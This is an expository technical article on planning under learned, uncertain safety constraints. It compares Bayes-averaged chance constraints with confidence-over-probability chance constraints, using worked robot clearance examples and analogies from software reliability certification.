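# Bayes-averaged and confidence-over-probability chance constraints on learned safety constraints

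## What does it mean to plan under a safety constraint that was learned and is still uncertain?

A safety constraint is a condition that an automated agent's behaviour must meet, however well the task is going. For example, a robot arm must stay out of a space where people work, and a car must keep some minimum distance from the car ahead. Planning under a constraint means choosing the best behaviour among those that satisfy it. Most planning methods start from a constraint that an engineer wrote. In constraint learning, the agent instead infers the constraint from what people do or from how they judge its behaviour. It usually ends up with several candidate constraints and a probability for each, and the planner has to choose a course of action before anyone knows which candidate is right.

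### Why infer a constraint at all

Writing constraints by hand takes time and invites mistakes. Some constraints also vary from user to user, so nobody could list them in advance (Papadimitriou and Brown, 2024, *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*). Others vary with circumstances. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway, where a gap that is fine in slow, dense traffic and good weather is too small when cars are moving fast in the rain.

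A learner can infer such rules from people who already behave safely. If it knows that a demonstrator wanted the shortest way to a door but took a longer one, something probably ruled out the shorter one. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, sort the methods built on this idea into two families, one that usually needs the system's equations of motion and one that usually needs extensive trial runs. The learner can also use feedback from a person who compares two runs or labels a run safe or unsafe. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, describe this feedback as cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes Safe RLHF, which uses the same kind of data for language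 models and learns a reward function and a constraint function together from people's preferences.

Teaching the agent a penalty for bad states instead of a constraint can fail when conditions change. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the shortest path earns a reward of 10 but crosses a state that the expert avoids, and the expert's path earns 9. A penalty of 1.1 on the avoided state explains the expert's choice, since it reduces the short path's value to 8.9. But in a place where the longer path earns only 8.8, the penalised agent crosses the avoided state, while an agent that had learned a prohibition would still stay out.

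### Many constraints fit the same behaviour

Behaviour rarely singles out one constraint. Liu and colleagues call the problem ill-posed, and they draw a single demonstrated path next to three different forbidden regions, any of which would explain it. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, point out that the set of explanations is often infinite. They give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where nobody can guarantee that a new movement is safe unless the demonstrations run up against every one of the many constraints. Earlier work planned movements that satisfy every constraint consistent with the data, but according to Chou and colleagues, in most realistic cases so many constraints remain possible that no plan satisfies them all.

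The opposite response is to pick the single best explanation and act on it. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They acknowledge that this alone would forbid everything the demonstrator did not do, so they add small constraints one at a time and stop when another would improve the fit too little. They tried the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle, with the floor divided into one-foot squares. It found the obstacle, missed some of its squares, and marked three squares where there was nothing to avoid. That is a decent result for so little data, but a planner that receives only the finished map cannot tell which marked squares are wrong.

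Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022), in *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, infer a probability distribution over constraints, whereas earlier work produced a single estimate. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) draws several possible constraints from such a distribution. The spread among the draws reflects what the demonstrations leave uncertain, and the method then requests new demonstrations that should narrow that spread.

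### Bayes' rule for constraints

Let θ stand for a constraint hypothesis, meaning one candidate for the true constraint, and let θ* be the true one, which the agent does not know. Let D be the demonstrations or feedback. Bayes' rule gives

p(θ | D) = p(D | θ) p(θ) / Σ p(D | θ′) p(θ′),

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses θ′ (for a continuous range of hypotheses an integral takes its place). The prior p(θ) is the probability of the hypothesis before any data. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a person who is obeying θ would produce these data. The result, p(θ | D), is the posterior.

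Most of the modelling goes into the likelihood. Scobee and Sastry assume that people favour high-reward paths without always finding the best one. For a path ξ with reward R(ξ),

p(ξ | θ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z(θ) if ξ respects θ, and 0 if it does not.

Z(θ) is the sum of exp(βR) over all the paths that θ permits, where R is a path's reward and β measures how reliably the demonstrator pursues reward. The demonstrator chooses at random when β = 0 and approaches a perfect optimiser as β grows. The formula is exact only where actions have predictable results.

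In a made-up example, three routes cross a room: a straight one of 4 metres, a north detour of 5 and a south detour of 6. Reward is minus the length, and β = 1. Three candidate keep-out zones are equally probable at the start, and one person takes the north detour. Under zone A, which closes only the straight route, the likelihood of that choice is e⁻⁵ / (e⁻⁵ + e⁻⁶), or about 0.73. The same calculation gives the likelihoods under the other two zones.

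| Keep-out zone | Routes it closes | Likelihood of the north detour | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | straight | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| B | south | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| C | straight and south | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Zone B gets a low probability because it leaves the short route open, which makes the detour hard to explain. Zone C gets the highest probability because it permits only the path the person took. This is the forbid-everything problem again, and in a Bayesian treatment the prior has to limit it. If larger zones are given lower prior probabilities, so that the priors are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, zone A leads with 0.49 and C drops to 0.33. One path is weak evidence, so the answer still depends a good deal on the assumptions.

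The posterior also depends on how the demonstrator is assumed to behave. If the priors are equal and the demonstrator is assumed to optimise perfectly, B is ruled out and A and C each have probability one half. Watching the same person take the same detour again would not change this. Chou and colleagues use a similar all-or-nothing likelihood. They give a hypothesis zero probability unless the demonstration is locally optimal under it, meaning that no small change to the path would improve it, and rescale the prior probabilities of the remaining hypotheses to sum to one.

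For feedback, the rule stays the same and only the likelihood changes. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a person prefers run 1 to run 2 as 1 / (1 + exp(C₁ − C₂)), where C₁ and C₂ are the safety costs of the two runs. Papadimitriou and Brown use a variant of it to compute a posterior from runs that a person has sorted into better and worse groups. Li and colleagues warn that the standard model can make a policy look safer than it is. Real safety costs have a long upper tail, because one collision tends to lead to more trouble, but the model tends to produce a symmetric spread of costs and so underestimate their average. Such errors in the likelihood carry over to the posterior and can't be detected from its probabilities.

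### Which rule is true, and how the run turns out

The posterior represents the agent's uncertainty about the constraint. Even if the agent knew the true constraint, it would still face uncertainty about what happens when it acts, because wheels slip, motors overshoot and people step into the way. Liu and colleagues call this execution randomness aleatoric, while ignorance about a fixed fact, such as the constraint, is usually called epistemic. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) simulates execution randomness on a grid where every move has a one-in-ten chance of going in one of the seven other directions. Even a careful demonstrator sometimes lands in a bad square there, so the learner's likelihood has to separate the demonstrator's choices from the slips.

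The agent may slip or overshoot differently on each run, but the true constraint stays the same. A plan that crosses a forbidden zone because the agent favoured the wrong hypothesis about the constraint will therefore cross it on every run.

To keep them apart, fix a plan π (a trajectory, or a policy that reacts to events) and a hypothesis θ, and define the violation rate

v(π, θ) = the probability that one run of π breaks the constraint, if θ is the true constraint.

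This probability reflects only randomness in execution, not the posterior, because the definition holds θ fixed. In the room example, suppose the robot plans the north detour but drifts into the straight corridor on 3 runs in 100. Its violation rate v is then 0.03 under zones A and C and 0 under zone B. If the robot never drifted and nothing else were random, v would be either 0 or 1 for every pair of plan and hypothesis.

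### Chance constraints

When the constraint is known, there is a standard way to tolerate a little execution randomness. A chance constraint requires

v(π, θ) ≤ ε,

where the threshold ε is the largest acceptable violation probability, for instance 0.05. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe it as a compromise, because insisting that the constraint hold for every possible disturbance can be too expensive or simply impossible. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972), in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*, trace the idea to a heating-oil schedule for Standard Oil of New Jersey, the subject of Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, where the company's policy of meeting all demand could hold in almost any weather but not in all of it. Charnes and Cooper (1959), in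 *Chance-Constrained Programming*, then defined the approach for planning under uncertainty more generally.

Chance constraints can apply to single steps as well as whole runs. McPherson and colleagues cap the probability of stepping into each dangerous state. They infer both the state and the cap from the demonstrations, so the learner also picks up the expert's tolerance for risk. Much of the work on safe reinforcement learning (training an agent by trial and reward, subject to safety limits) bounds an expected cost instead, as Li and colleagues do. Bounding the expected cost is equivalent to bounding the probability of a violation when a run's cost is 1 if it breaks the constraint and 0 otherwise, because the expected cost then equals that probability.

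The meaning of a chance constraint depends on how its probability is defined. Charnes and colleagues remarked that such a constraint has as many readings as the word "probability" does, and recent robotics work supports this. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) requires a robot to complete its task safely with probability at least 1 − α, but that probability is also taken over a random draw of the planning problem, so it does not guarantee this level of safety for any particular problem. With a learned constraint the ambiguity is more basic, because v(π, θ) takes a different value for each hypothesis and the inequality does not specify which value must be small.

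### A robot, a workbench and a clearance

For example, a robot drives past a workbench where someone is working. The plan π is a single number m, the clearance the robot aims to leave at its closest point. Steering is imperfect, so the actual clearance X on a given run follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. The robot must leave a clearance of at least θ. Nobody has specified θ, but the planner has learned a normal posterior for it from demonstrations or feedback, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. So σ measures randomness in execution, and τ measures uncertainty about the constraint. The steering error does not depend on θ.

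A run breaks the constraint when X falls below θ. For a fixed θ,

v(m, θ) = P(X < θ) = P((X − m)/σ < (θ − m)/σ) = Φ((θ − m)/σ).

The middle step subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which turns X into a standard normal variable, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Φ(z) is the probability that such a variable falls below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, Φ(−1) is about 0.16, Φ(−1.645) is 0.05 and Φ(−2) is about 0.023. A robot that plans for exactly the required clearance has z = 0, so it breaks the rule on half its runs. If θ were known, keeping the violation rate at 5% or less would take a planned clearance of at least θ + 1.645σ.

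Suppose σ = 4 cm, μ = 30 cm and τ = 3 cm, and the robot plans to pass at 40 cm. (A normal posterior allows a negative required clearance, but here zero is ten standard deviations below the mean.) If the required clearance is 30 cm, its posterior mean, the violation rate is Φ(−2.5), about 0.6%. If it is 27 cm, the rate is 0.06%, and if it is 33 cm, the rate is 4.0%, about seventy times the rate at 27 cm. The probability that the required clearance is between 27 and 33 cm is about two thirds. There is also a 2.3% probability that it is more than 36 cm, in which case the plan breaks the rule on more than 15% of its runs.

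## What does each of the two requirements guarantee?

The workbench robot's plan to pass at 40 cm has a different violation rate under each hypothesis about the required clearance. To approve or reject the plan, a planner can average these rates and compare the average with a threshold. Or it can compare each rate with the threshold separately and add up the posterior probabilities of the hypotheses under which the plan meets the threshold.

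### The two requirements in symbols

The averaged constraint requires

E[v(π, θ) | D] = Σ p(θ | D) v(π, θ) ≤ ε,

where the sum runs over all the constraint hypotheses. In words, the posterior mean of the violation rate must be at most ε. By the law of total probability, this mean is also the probability that the next run of π breaks the true constraint, given the data.

The confidence constraint requires

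P(v(π, θ) ≤ ε | D) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inequality inside the brackets is the ordinary chance constraint for a known θ, and the outer probability is the posterior probability that this constraint holds. With ε = δ = 0.05, the plan must have at least a 95% posterior probability of breaking the constraint on no more than 5% of its runs. Equivalently, the plan's violation rate must be at most ε under every hypothesis in some credible set, which is a set of hypotheses that together hold at least 1 − δ of the posterior probability.

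For the robot at 40 cm, the difference between the actual and the required clearance, X − θ, is normal with mean 40 − 30 = 10 cm and standard deviation √(4² + 3²) = 5 cm. It is negative with probability Φ(−2), so the averaged violation rate is about 2.3%. The violation rate is at most 5% when θ is at most 40 − 1.645 × 4 = 33.4 cm, which has posterior probability Φ(1.14), about 87%. At ε = δ = 0.05, the plan therefore satisfies the averaged constraint but fails the confidence constraint.

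Averaging combines execution randomness and doubt about the constraint into one probability, so the averaged constraint has a single parameter, ε. A 10% posterior probability of breaking the rule on 40% of runs counts the same as a known violation rate of 4%. The confidence constraint treats the two sources of uncertainty separately, with a parameter for each. The threshold ε limits how often the plan may break the constraint, and the doubt level δ limits how much posterior probability may lie on hypotheses under which the plan breaks it more often than that. There is no particular reason to set ε and δ equal, though the examples here do.

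Both requirements differ from planning for the average hypothesis. Putting the posterior mean of θ, 30 cm, into the formula gives a violation rate of 0.6%, about a quarter of the averaged rate. This shortcut underestimates the averaged rate because the violation rate rises much more when θ is above 30 cm than it falls when θ is below. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* (2026) compares the same shortcut with a constraint that must hold with a stated posterior probability, and notes that the shortcut does not explicitly control the probability of violation under the full posterior.

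Statisticians have used both requirements for decades under other names. A tolerance interval is a range meant to contain a given share of a product's measurements, such as measurements of a drug's potency. In *Tolerance Intervals Using Dirichlet Processes*, Choi, Pourmohamad and Sansó (2025) distinguish intervals that contain a share β with posterior probability at least γ from intervals that contain β on average over the posterior. If a measurement outside the interval stands for a run that breaks the constraint, with β = 1 − ε and γ = 1 − δ, the first kind is the confidence constraint and the second is the averaged constraint. In their simulations, the average-based intervals were shorter and varied less, and Choi et al. consider these intervals a practical choice unless the user needs a stricter guarantee.

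Wu, Zhu and Zhou (2016), in *A Bayesian Risk Approach to Data-driven Stochastic Optimization*, derive both constraints from the same method. They compute a decision's expected cost under each hypothesis, then summarise the posterior distribution of that expected cost with a risk measure. If a run costs 1 when it has a violation and 0 otherwise, the expected cost is the violation probability v. Capping the posterior mean of v at ε gives the averaged constraint. Capping its (1 − δ)-quantile at ε gives the confidence constraint, because that quantile is at most ε exactly when v ≤ ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ.

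*Bayesian Chance Constrained Optimization* (Jaiswal, Honnappa and Rao, 2021) minimises a cost subject to constraints that must hold with a stated posterior probability. Its example is a service desk with unknown arrival and service rates, which needs enough staff to serve the typical customer within a set time with high probability. Waiting times would vary even if the rates were known, so the problem has the same two layers of uncertainty as the robot's.

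### What each requirement leaves unbounded

Under the averaged constraint, a plan can have a violation rate as high as ε/p under a hypothesis with posterior probability p, provided it never breaks the rule under the others. This limit loosens as p falls and disappears once p is no larger than ε. With ε = 0.05, a plan can pass even though it is certain to break the rule under a hypothesis that has a one-in-twenty chance of being right.

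A design can pass the averaged test and fail the confidence test with ordinary engineering numbers. In *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026) consider a structure whose strength has to exceed its load. If engineers knew the mean and spread of both quantities exactly, the failure probability would be 0.27%. Allowing for uncertainty about those parameters, before any measurements, raises the average failure probability to 2.2%, and its 95th percentile is 11%. At ε = δ = 0.05, the structure would pass the averaged test but fail the confidence test, because the 95th percentile is more than twice the 5% threshold.

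The confidence constraint does not limit the violation rate within the excluded δ of the posterior, where a rate of 0.06 counts the same as a rate of 1. Once a plan exceeds the threshold under some hypothesis, the constraint does not penalise a higher violation rate under that hypothesis, so a planner will raise the rate further if doing so gains speed. A cap on the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean violation rate over the worst δ share of the posterior, would remove that incentive.

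The confidence constraint also treats all rates between 0 and ε alike. Consider a plan with a violation rate of 0.05 under 95% of the posterior and a rate of 1 under the rest. It passes at ε = δ = 0.05, but the probability of a violation on its next run is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 1 = 0.0975, nearly double the 0.05 that the averaged constraint allows. So the confidence constraint isn't always the stricter of the two.

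### What a posterior confidence of 95% means

A posterior confidence of 95% is a probability given one dataset, one prior and one likelihood, so it does not mean that the method is right in 95% of cases. It also changes with the prior. In the example with three keep-out zones, a plan that is safe unless zone C is the true one has a posterior confidence of 50% under equal priors and 67% when the larger zone starts with a lower prior, although the person walked the same path in both cases. Coverage is the long-run success rate, meaning how often the claim v ≤ ε is correct when the whole procedure is repeated with fresh data while the truth stays fixed. *Chance-constrained optimization with tight confidence bounds* (2017), for instance, bounds the violation probability of a solution with a confidence that refers to the random samples used to find it. The two kinds of confidence can differ greatly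 in small samples. Choi and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets of ten measurements each from a heavy-tailed distribution, and gave a prior centred on a normal distribution as much weight as the data. Their intervals were supposed to contain at least 95% of the population with 95% confidence, but in 59% of the datasets they contained less. With 1,000 measurements per dataset, the failures fell to 6%, close to the intended 5%. A theorem of Wu and colleagues implies that posterior confidence approaches coverage as data accumulate, if the model is right and sufficiently regular. When data are scarce, the prior can dominate, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the same warning about cars with few or no recorded failures.

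### Two plans with the same average

Suppose a planner has two candidate plans, P and Q. Plan P never breaks the constraint under hypotheses with a total posterior probability of 0.9, but breaks it on 40% of runs under the remaining hypotheses. Plan Q breaks it on 4% of runs whichever hypothesis is true. For example, P might be a route that is entirely safe unless a suspected keep-out zone is real, and Q a route that avoids the zone but passes close to a known obstacle.

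Both plans have an averaged violation rate of 0.04, so both satisfy the averaged constraint at ε = 0.05. Only Q satisfies the confidence constraint at ε = δ = 0.05, because the posterior probability that P stays within the threshold is 0.9, below the required 0.95. P also passes if δ is relaxed to 0.10. P would still pass at that δ if its violation rate under the bad hypotheses were 1 instead of 0.4, but its averaged rate would then be 0.10, so it would fail the averaged constraint.

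Plans P and Q each have a 4% chance of a violation on a single run. They differ over repeated runs because the true constraint stays the same from one run to the next. If we write v for v(π, θ), the probability that two runs both violate the constraint is E[v²], which is 0.1 × 0.4² = 0.016 for P and 0.04² = 0.0016 for Q. A violation under P also rules out the favourable hypotheses, under which it could not have happened, so the chance of a violation on the next run rises from 4% to 40%, whereas under Q it stays at 4%.

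### From one run to many

To find the probability of K runs without a violation, first hold θ fixed. Only execution randomness then remains, and if it is independent from run to run, the probability of K clean runs is (1 − v)^K. The agent does not know θ, so it averages this over the posterior:

P(no violation in K runs | D) = E[(1 − v)^K | D].

It is tempting to average first and take the power afterwards, which gives (1 − E[v])^K. That would be correct if nature drew a new true constraint before every run. With one fixed constraint, the correct probability is never lower than this and usually higher. The function (1 − x)^K is convex for x between 0 and 1, since its second derivative, K(K − 1)(1 − x)^(K−2), is never negative there. Jensen's inequality states that the mean of a convex function is at least the function of the mean, so

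E[(1 − v)^K] ≥ (1 − E[v])^K.

The two sides are equal when K = 1, or when v is the same under every hypothesis, as it is for plan Q. Plans like Q therefore have the lowest chance of a clean record among all plans that average 0.04. Over ten runs, that chance is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.90 for P and 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66 for Q.

| | Plan P | Plan Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation on one run | 0.04 | 0.04 |
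| Expected violations in 10 runs | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Chance of no violation in 10 runs | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Chance of 3 or more violations in 10 runs | 0.083 | 0.006 |
| Chance of no violation in 100 runs | 0.90 | 0.02 |
| Averaged constraint, ε = 0.05 | passes | passes |
| Confidence constraint, ε = δ = 0.05 | fails | passes |

P fails the confidence constraint, yet it is more likely than Q to get through ten runs, or a hundred, without a violation. However, there is a 10% chance that the unfavourable hypothesis is true, in which case P will average four violations in every ten runs until somebody stops it. Whether that risk is worse than Q's steady rate of isolated violations depends on how the decision-maker's loss function adds up the harm from several violations.

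If a plan satisfies the averaged constraint, the expected number of violations in K runs is at most Kε, even if the runs are not independent. If they are independent, the probability of no violations is at least (1 − ε)^K, which is 0.60 for ten runs at ε = 0.05. The averaged constraint guarantees little about the long-run share of runs that end in a violation. Plan P has an average violation probability of 4%, but its long-run share will settle at either 0 or 40%.

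The confidence constraint directly limits the long-run share of runs with a violation, which is at most ε with posterior probability at least 1 − δ. Its guarantee for K runs without a violation is slightly weaker than the averaged constraint's. The probability is at least (1 − δ)(1 − ε)^K, or 0.57 for ten runs with ε and δ both at 0.05.

People who certify safety-critical software face the same choice between a claim about a rate and a claim about future runs. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, say an assessor may want to establish confidence in an upper bound on the failure probability, or the probability that the software will not fail in its next m uses. They find that the prior giving the worst answer, among all those consistent with the assessor's stated beliefs, depends on which claim the assessor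 is making. A designer who picks a cautious prior for the confidence constraint therefore can't assume it is also the cautious choice for a prediction about the next K runs.

### A fleet that shares one learned constraint

The number of runs grows quickly when many machines use the same learned constraint. Suppose a manufacturer learns θ once, copies the result into a thousand robots, and runs each robot once. With plan Q, it should expect about 40 violations, give or take a dozen. With plan P, there is a 90% chance of no violations and a 10% chance of around 400.

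The variance of the share of violating runs, N/K, makes the reason clear. It has two parts:

Var(N/K) = E[v(1 − v)]/K + Var(v).

The first part comes from execution randomness and shrinks as the fleet makes more runs. The second comes from doubt about the constraint and does not shrink however many robots there are, because they share one constraint and are either all right or all wrong about it. For P the standard deviation of the share levels off at 0.12, and for Q it falls towards zero. If each robot instead learned a separate constraint from its own user and the mistakes were independent, a thousand robots following P would produce about 40 violations on their first runs, much like Q, because only about a hundred of them would have the constraint wrong.

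Aviation has long dealt with this problem, because every aircraft of one type flies with the same software. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) compares evidence that a program rarely fails with evidence that it probably contains no dangerous fault. It considers 400 airliners that each make 300 flights a year for 30 years, or 3.6 million flights in total. Even if the probability of failure is one in ten million per flight, the chance that the fleet never has a failure is only 0.70. For a million cars making 300 trips a year for ten years, a failure probability of one in a billion per trip leaves a 5% chance of no failures. A 90% probability that the software has no dangerous fault guarantees at least a 90% chance of no failures over any number of trips, and plan P has the same advantage over plan Q.

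It has the same weakness. Bertolino and Strigini point out that being 99% sure a program is faultless gives no indication of how often it would fail if it did have a fault. The guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket, for example, had a defect that was certain to cause the loss of the mission. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, discuss avionics software with a 90% chance of having no catastrophic fault and a 10% chance of failing on, say, 1% of flights. They argue that the 90% chance would be enough to meet the regulators' demand that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure in the entire life of the aircraft type, but that the other 10% would probably seem unacceptable. If the software did have such a fault, an airline with a hundred flights a day would expect a catastrophe every day. For learned constraints, this is an argument for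 also limiting the violation rate under unlikely hypotheses, which neither requirement does on its own.

One way to limit the damage is to start with a small fleet. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, write the probability that n flights pass without failure as

p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ,

where p is the probability that the software is free of faults and q is its failure probability per flight if it is not. With p = 0.9 and q = 0.4 this is the formula for plan P. They note that flight tests before certification might provide about a thousand flights, while the Airbus A320 family had already made more than 62 million. Their proposal is to certify a small number of aircraft for the first six months or so, and then to use the clean record as evidence for a larger fleet in the next six. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing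 Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes the same idea for self-driving cars under the name "confidence bootstrapping". *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) cites an argument that staging of this kind is inevitable, since safety claims have a non-negligible chance of being wrong.

The approach works very well for plan P. After ten clean runs, the posterior probability of the unfavourable hypothesis drops from 10% to 0.07%, and the chance that the next ten runs are also clean is 99.9%. Lower violation rates are harder to rule out. If the unfavourable hypothesis implied a rate of 0.4% instead of 40%, a hundred clean runs would reduce its probability only from 10% to about 7%. Strigini and Povyakalo avoid needing to know the rate by assuming whichever value gives the worst prediction. Even under this assumption, if the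 software started with a 90% chance of being faultless, a fleet that completes a year without failures has a better than 95% chance of completing another.

These calculations assume that each run is an independent test. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that this assumption can make an assessment extremely optimistic, because software with a high failure probability may still be very likely to pass long testing. The first runs of a thousand robots, all made on a quiet morning in similar rooms, provide much less evidence than a thousand varied runs.

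Violations of a learned constraint can also be hard to notice. A software failure in an aircraft is usually obvious, but a robot that passes a workbench 5 cm too close leaves no trace. If the robots check their own runs against their most probable hypothesis, they will record no violations even if that hypothesis is false. A staged rollout therefore needs a separate source of information about violations, such as the people working at the bench.

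## When do the two agree, and when does one accept a plan that the other rejects?

The averaged constraint and the confidence constraint accept the same plans when the agent knows the true constraint, and also when execution is deterministic and δ = ε. When execution is random and the agent is uncertain about the constraint, either requirement can be stricter, depending on ε, δ and how much the violation rate varies across the posterior.

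### No randomness, or no doubt

Suppose a plan either certainly breaks or certainly respects the constraint under each hypothesis, so that v(π, θ) is always 1 or 0. Let q be the total posterior probability of the hypotheses under which the plan breaks it. The averaged violation rate is

E[v | D] = q × 1 + (1 − q) × 0 = q,

so the averaged constraint requires q ≤ ε. For any ε below 1, v ≤ ε holds exactly when v = 0, which has posterior probability 1 − q. The confidence constraint therefore requires 1 − q ≥ 1 − δ, or q ≤ δ. Both requirements cap the same number, and when δ = ε they are the same requirement. When δ and ε differ, the one with the smaller cap is stricter.

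In the room with three keep-out zones, a robot that never drifts and takes the south detour breaks the constraint if zone B or zone C is the true one. Under equal priors, its averaged violation rate is 0.13 + 0.50 = 0.63. The posterior probability that its violation rate exceeds any threshold below 1, such as 5% or 1%, is also 0.63.

The open-loop planners of Chou and colleagues, which fix a path in advance, fall under this case. *Goal-driven Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Robust Decision-Making Under Model Uncertainty* may be another example. Its method picks posterior samples whose total weight reaches a chosen confidence level, then imposes the critical conditions on all of them. If those conditions depend only on the unknown parameters, a 95% level amounts to both the averaged constraint at ε = 0.05 and the confidence constraint at δ = 0.05.

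The two requirements still mostly agree when a plan's outcome is slightly random. Suppose the violation rate is at most 1% under some hypotheses and at least 99% under the rest, and let q now be the posterior probability of the rest. The averaged rate then lies between 0.99q and 0.01 + 0.99q. At ε = δ = 0.05, both requirements accept the plan if q is below 0.040 and both reject it if q is above 0.051, so they can disagree only when q is between those values.

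If the agent knows the constraint, the posterior puts probability 1 on θ*. The averaged rate is then v(π, θ*), and the posterior probability that v ≤ ε is either 1 or 0. Both requirements reduce to the ordinary chance constraint v(π, θ*) ≤ ε, and δ no longer matters. *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis* (2020) similarly states that a structure's failure probability equals its average if uncertainty about the model does not affect the structure's performance. In planning, the two requirements also agree if a plan has the same violation rate under every hypothesis, as plan Q does.

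### The workbench robot, solved

The example of the robot driving past a workbench includes both kinds of uncertainty. Its distributions are normal, so the planned clearance needed to meet each requirement has an exact formula. As before, the actual clearance X has mean m (the planned clearance) and standard deviation σ, and the posterior for the required clearance θ has mean μ and standard deviation τ. We write z(p) for the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so z(0.95) ≈ 1.645.

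A run breaks the rule when X − θ is negative. Since the steering error does not depend on θ, the variances add, and X − θ is normal with mean m − μ and standard deviation √(σ² + τ²). The averaged violation rate is Φ(−(m − μ)/√(σ² + τ²)), which is at most ε when

m ≥ μ + z(1−ε)·√(σ² + τ²).

The confidence constraint takes two steps. For a fixed θ, the violation rate is at most ε when θ ≤ m − z(1−ε)·σ. The posterior probability of this is Φ((m − z(1−ε)·σ − μ)/τ), which is at least 1 − δ when

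m ≥ μ + z(1−δ)·τ + z(1−ε)·σ.

The averaged constraint pools the two variances and adds one safety margin, while the confidence constraint adds a separate margin for each variance. The pooled formula is standard in structural engineering. Li and colleagues apply it to a structure whose strength and load vary randomly, with standard deviations of 10 and 4. In the robot's case, one of the variances comes from ignorance, but the formula is the same because the averaged constraint depends only on the total variance.

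The doubt margin also appears in *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, where Lobo, Zick and colleagues (2023) study agents that are unsure how their environment responds to actions. They look for a return that the agent will reach with posterior probability 1 − α. In the one-step case with a normal posterior, that return is the posterior mean minus z(1−α) standard deviations. They subtract the margin because the bad outcome is a low return, whereas for the robot it is a high required clearance.

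With a less precise robot and a vaguer rule than before (μ = 50 cm, σ = τ = 10 cm) and ε = δ = 0.05, the averaged constraint requires 50 + 1.645 × 14.14 = 73.3 cm, and the confidence constraint requires 50 + 16.45 + 16.45 = 82.9 cm. A robot that plans for 73.3 cm keeps its violation rate within 5% only if the required clearance is at most 56.8 cm, which has a posterior probability of about 75%. The averaged constraint therefore accepts a plan with about a 25% chance of a long-run violation rate above 5%. At 82.9 cm, the averaged violation rate is 1.0%, a fifth of what the averaged constraint allows.

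When δ = ε and both are below one half, the confidence constraint in this example requires at least as much clearance as the averaged one, because √(σ² + τ²) is never more than σ + τ. For a fixed pooled standard deviation, the gap is widest when σ = τ. With a pooled standard deviation of 14.14 cm, the averaged constraint requires 73.3 cm of clearance, while the confidence constraint requires 82.9 cm when σ = τ, 79.4 cm when one is three times the other, and 73.3 cm when either is zero.

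A low posterior confidence, such as 75%, doesn't always mean that the violation rate could be far above 5%. If τ is only 1 cm and σ is still 10 cm, the averaged constraint requires 66.5 cm, and the posterior confidence that the violation rate is within 5% drops to 53%. But the rate is almost the same under every plausible hypothesis, and the posterior probability that it exceeds 6.8% is only 5%. Another 1.6 cm of clearance would satisfy the confidence constraint. The confidence figure gives only the probability that the rate is within the threshold, so a designer who also wants to know how far the rate might exceed it has to look at the violation rates themselves.

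### Why the order can reverse

The averaged constraint becomes more demanding with a stricter threshold and a looser doubt level. At ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.2, it requires 50 + 3.09 × 14.14 = 93.7 cm, while the confidence constraint requires 50 + 0.84 × 10 + 3.09 × 10 = 89.3 cm.

At δ = 0.2 the planner can disregard the fifth of the posterior in which the required clearance is more than 58.4 cm, but the average still includes those hypotheses. If the required clearance is 70 cm, for instance, a robot that plans for 89.3 cm breaks the rule on 2.7% of its runs, 27 times the threshold ε. The averaged violation rate at 89.3 cm is 0.27%. At most 0.08 percentage points of this come from the 80% of the posterior within the threshold, so most of it comes from the disregarded fifth. When ε is this small, even a modest violation rate under unlikely hypotheses is enough to push the average above it.

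The two clearances are equal when

z(1−δ) = z(1−ε)·(√(σ² + τ²) − σ)/τ.

When σ = τ, the last factor is √2 − 1, about 0.41, which puts the crossover at δ = 0.10 for ε = 0.001 and at δ = 0.25 for ε = 0.05. The averaged constraint is stricter when δ is above the crossover, and the confidence constraint is stricter when δ is below it. In this example, an averaged constraint at 5% is therefore equivalent to a confidence constraint at 5% with 75% confidence. The crossover changes with the ratio of τ to σ, so no fixed δ makes the two constraints equivalent for every robot.

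### Bounds that hold for any posterior

Outside the normal example, each requirement still implies a version of the other, but only with different numbers.

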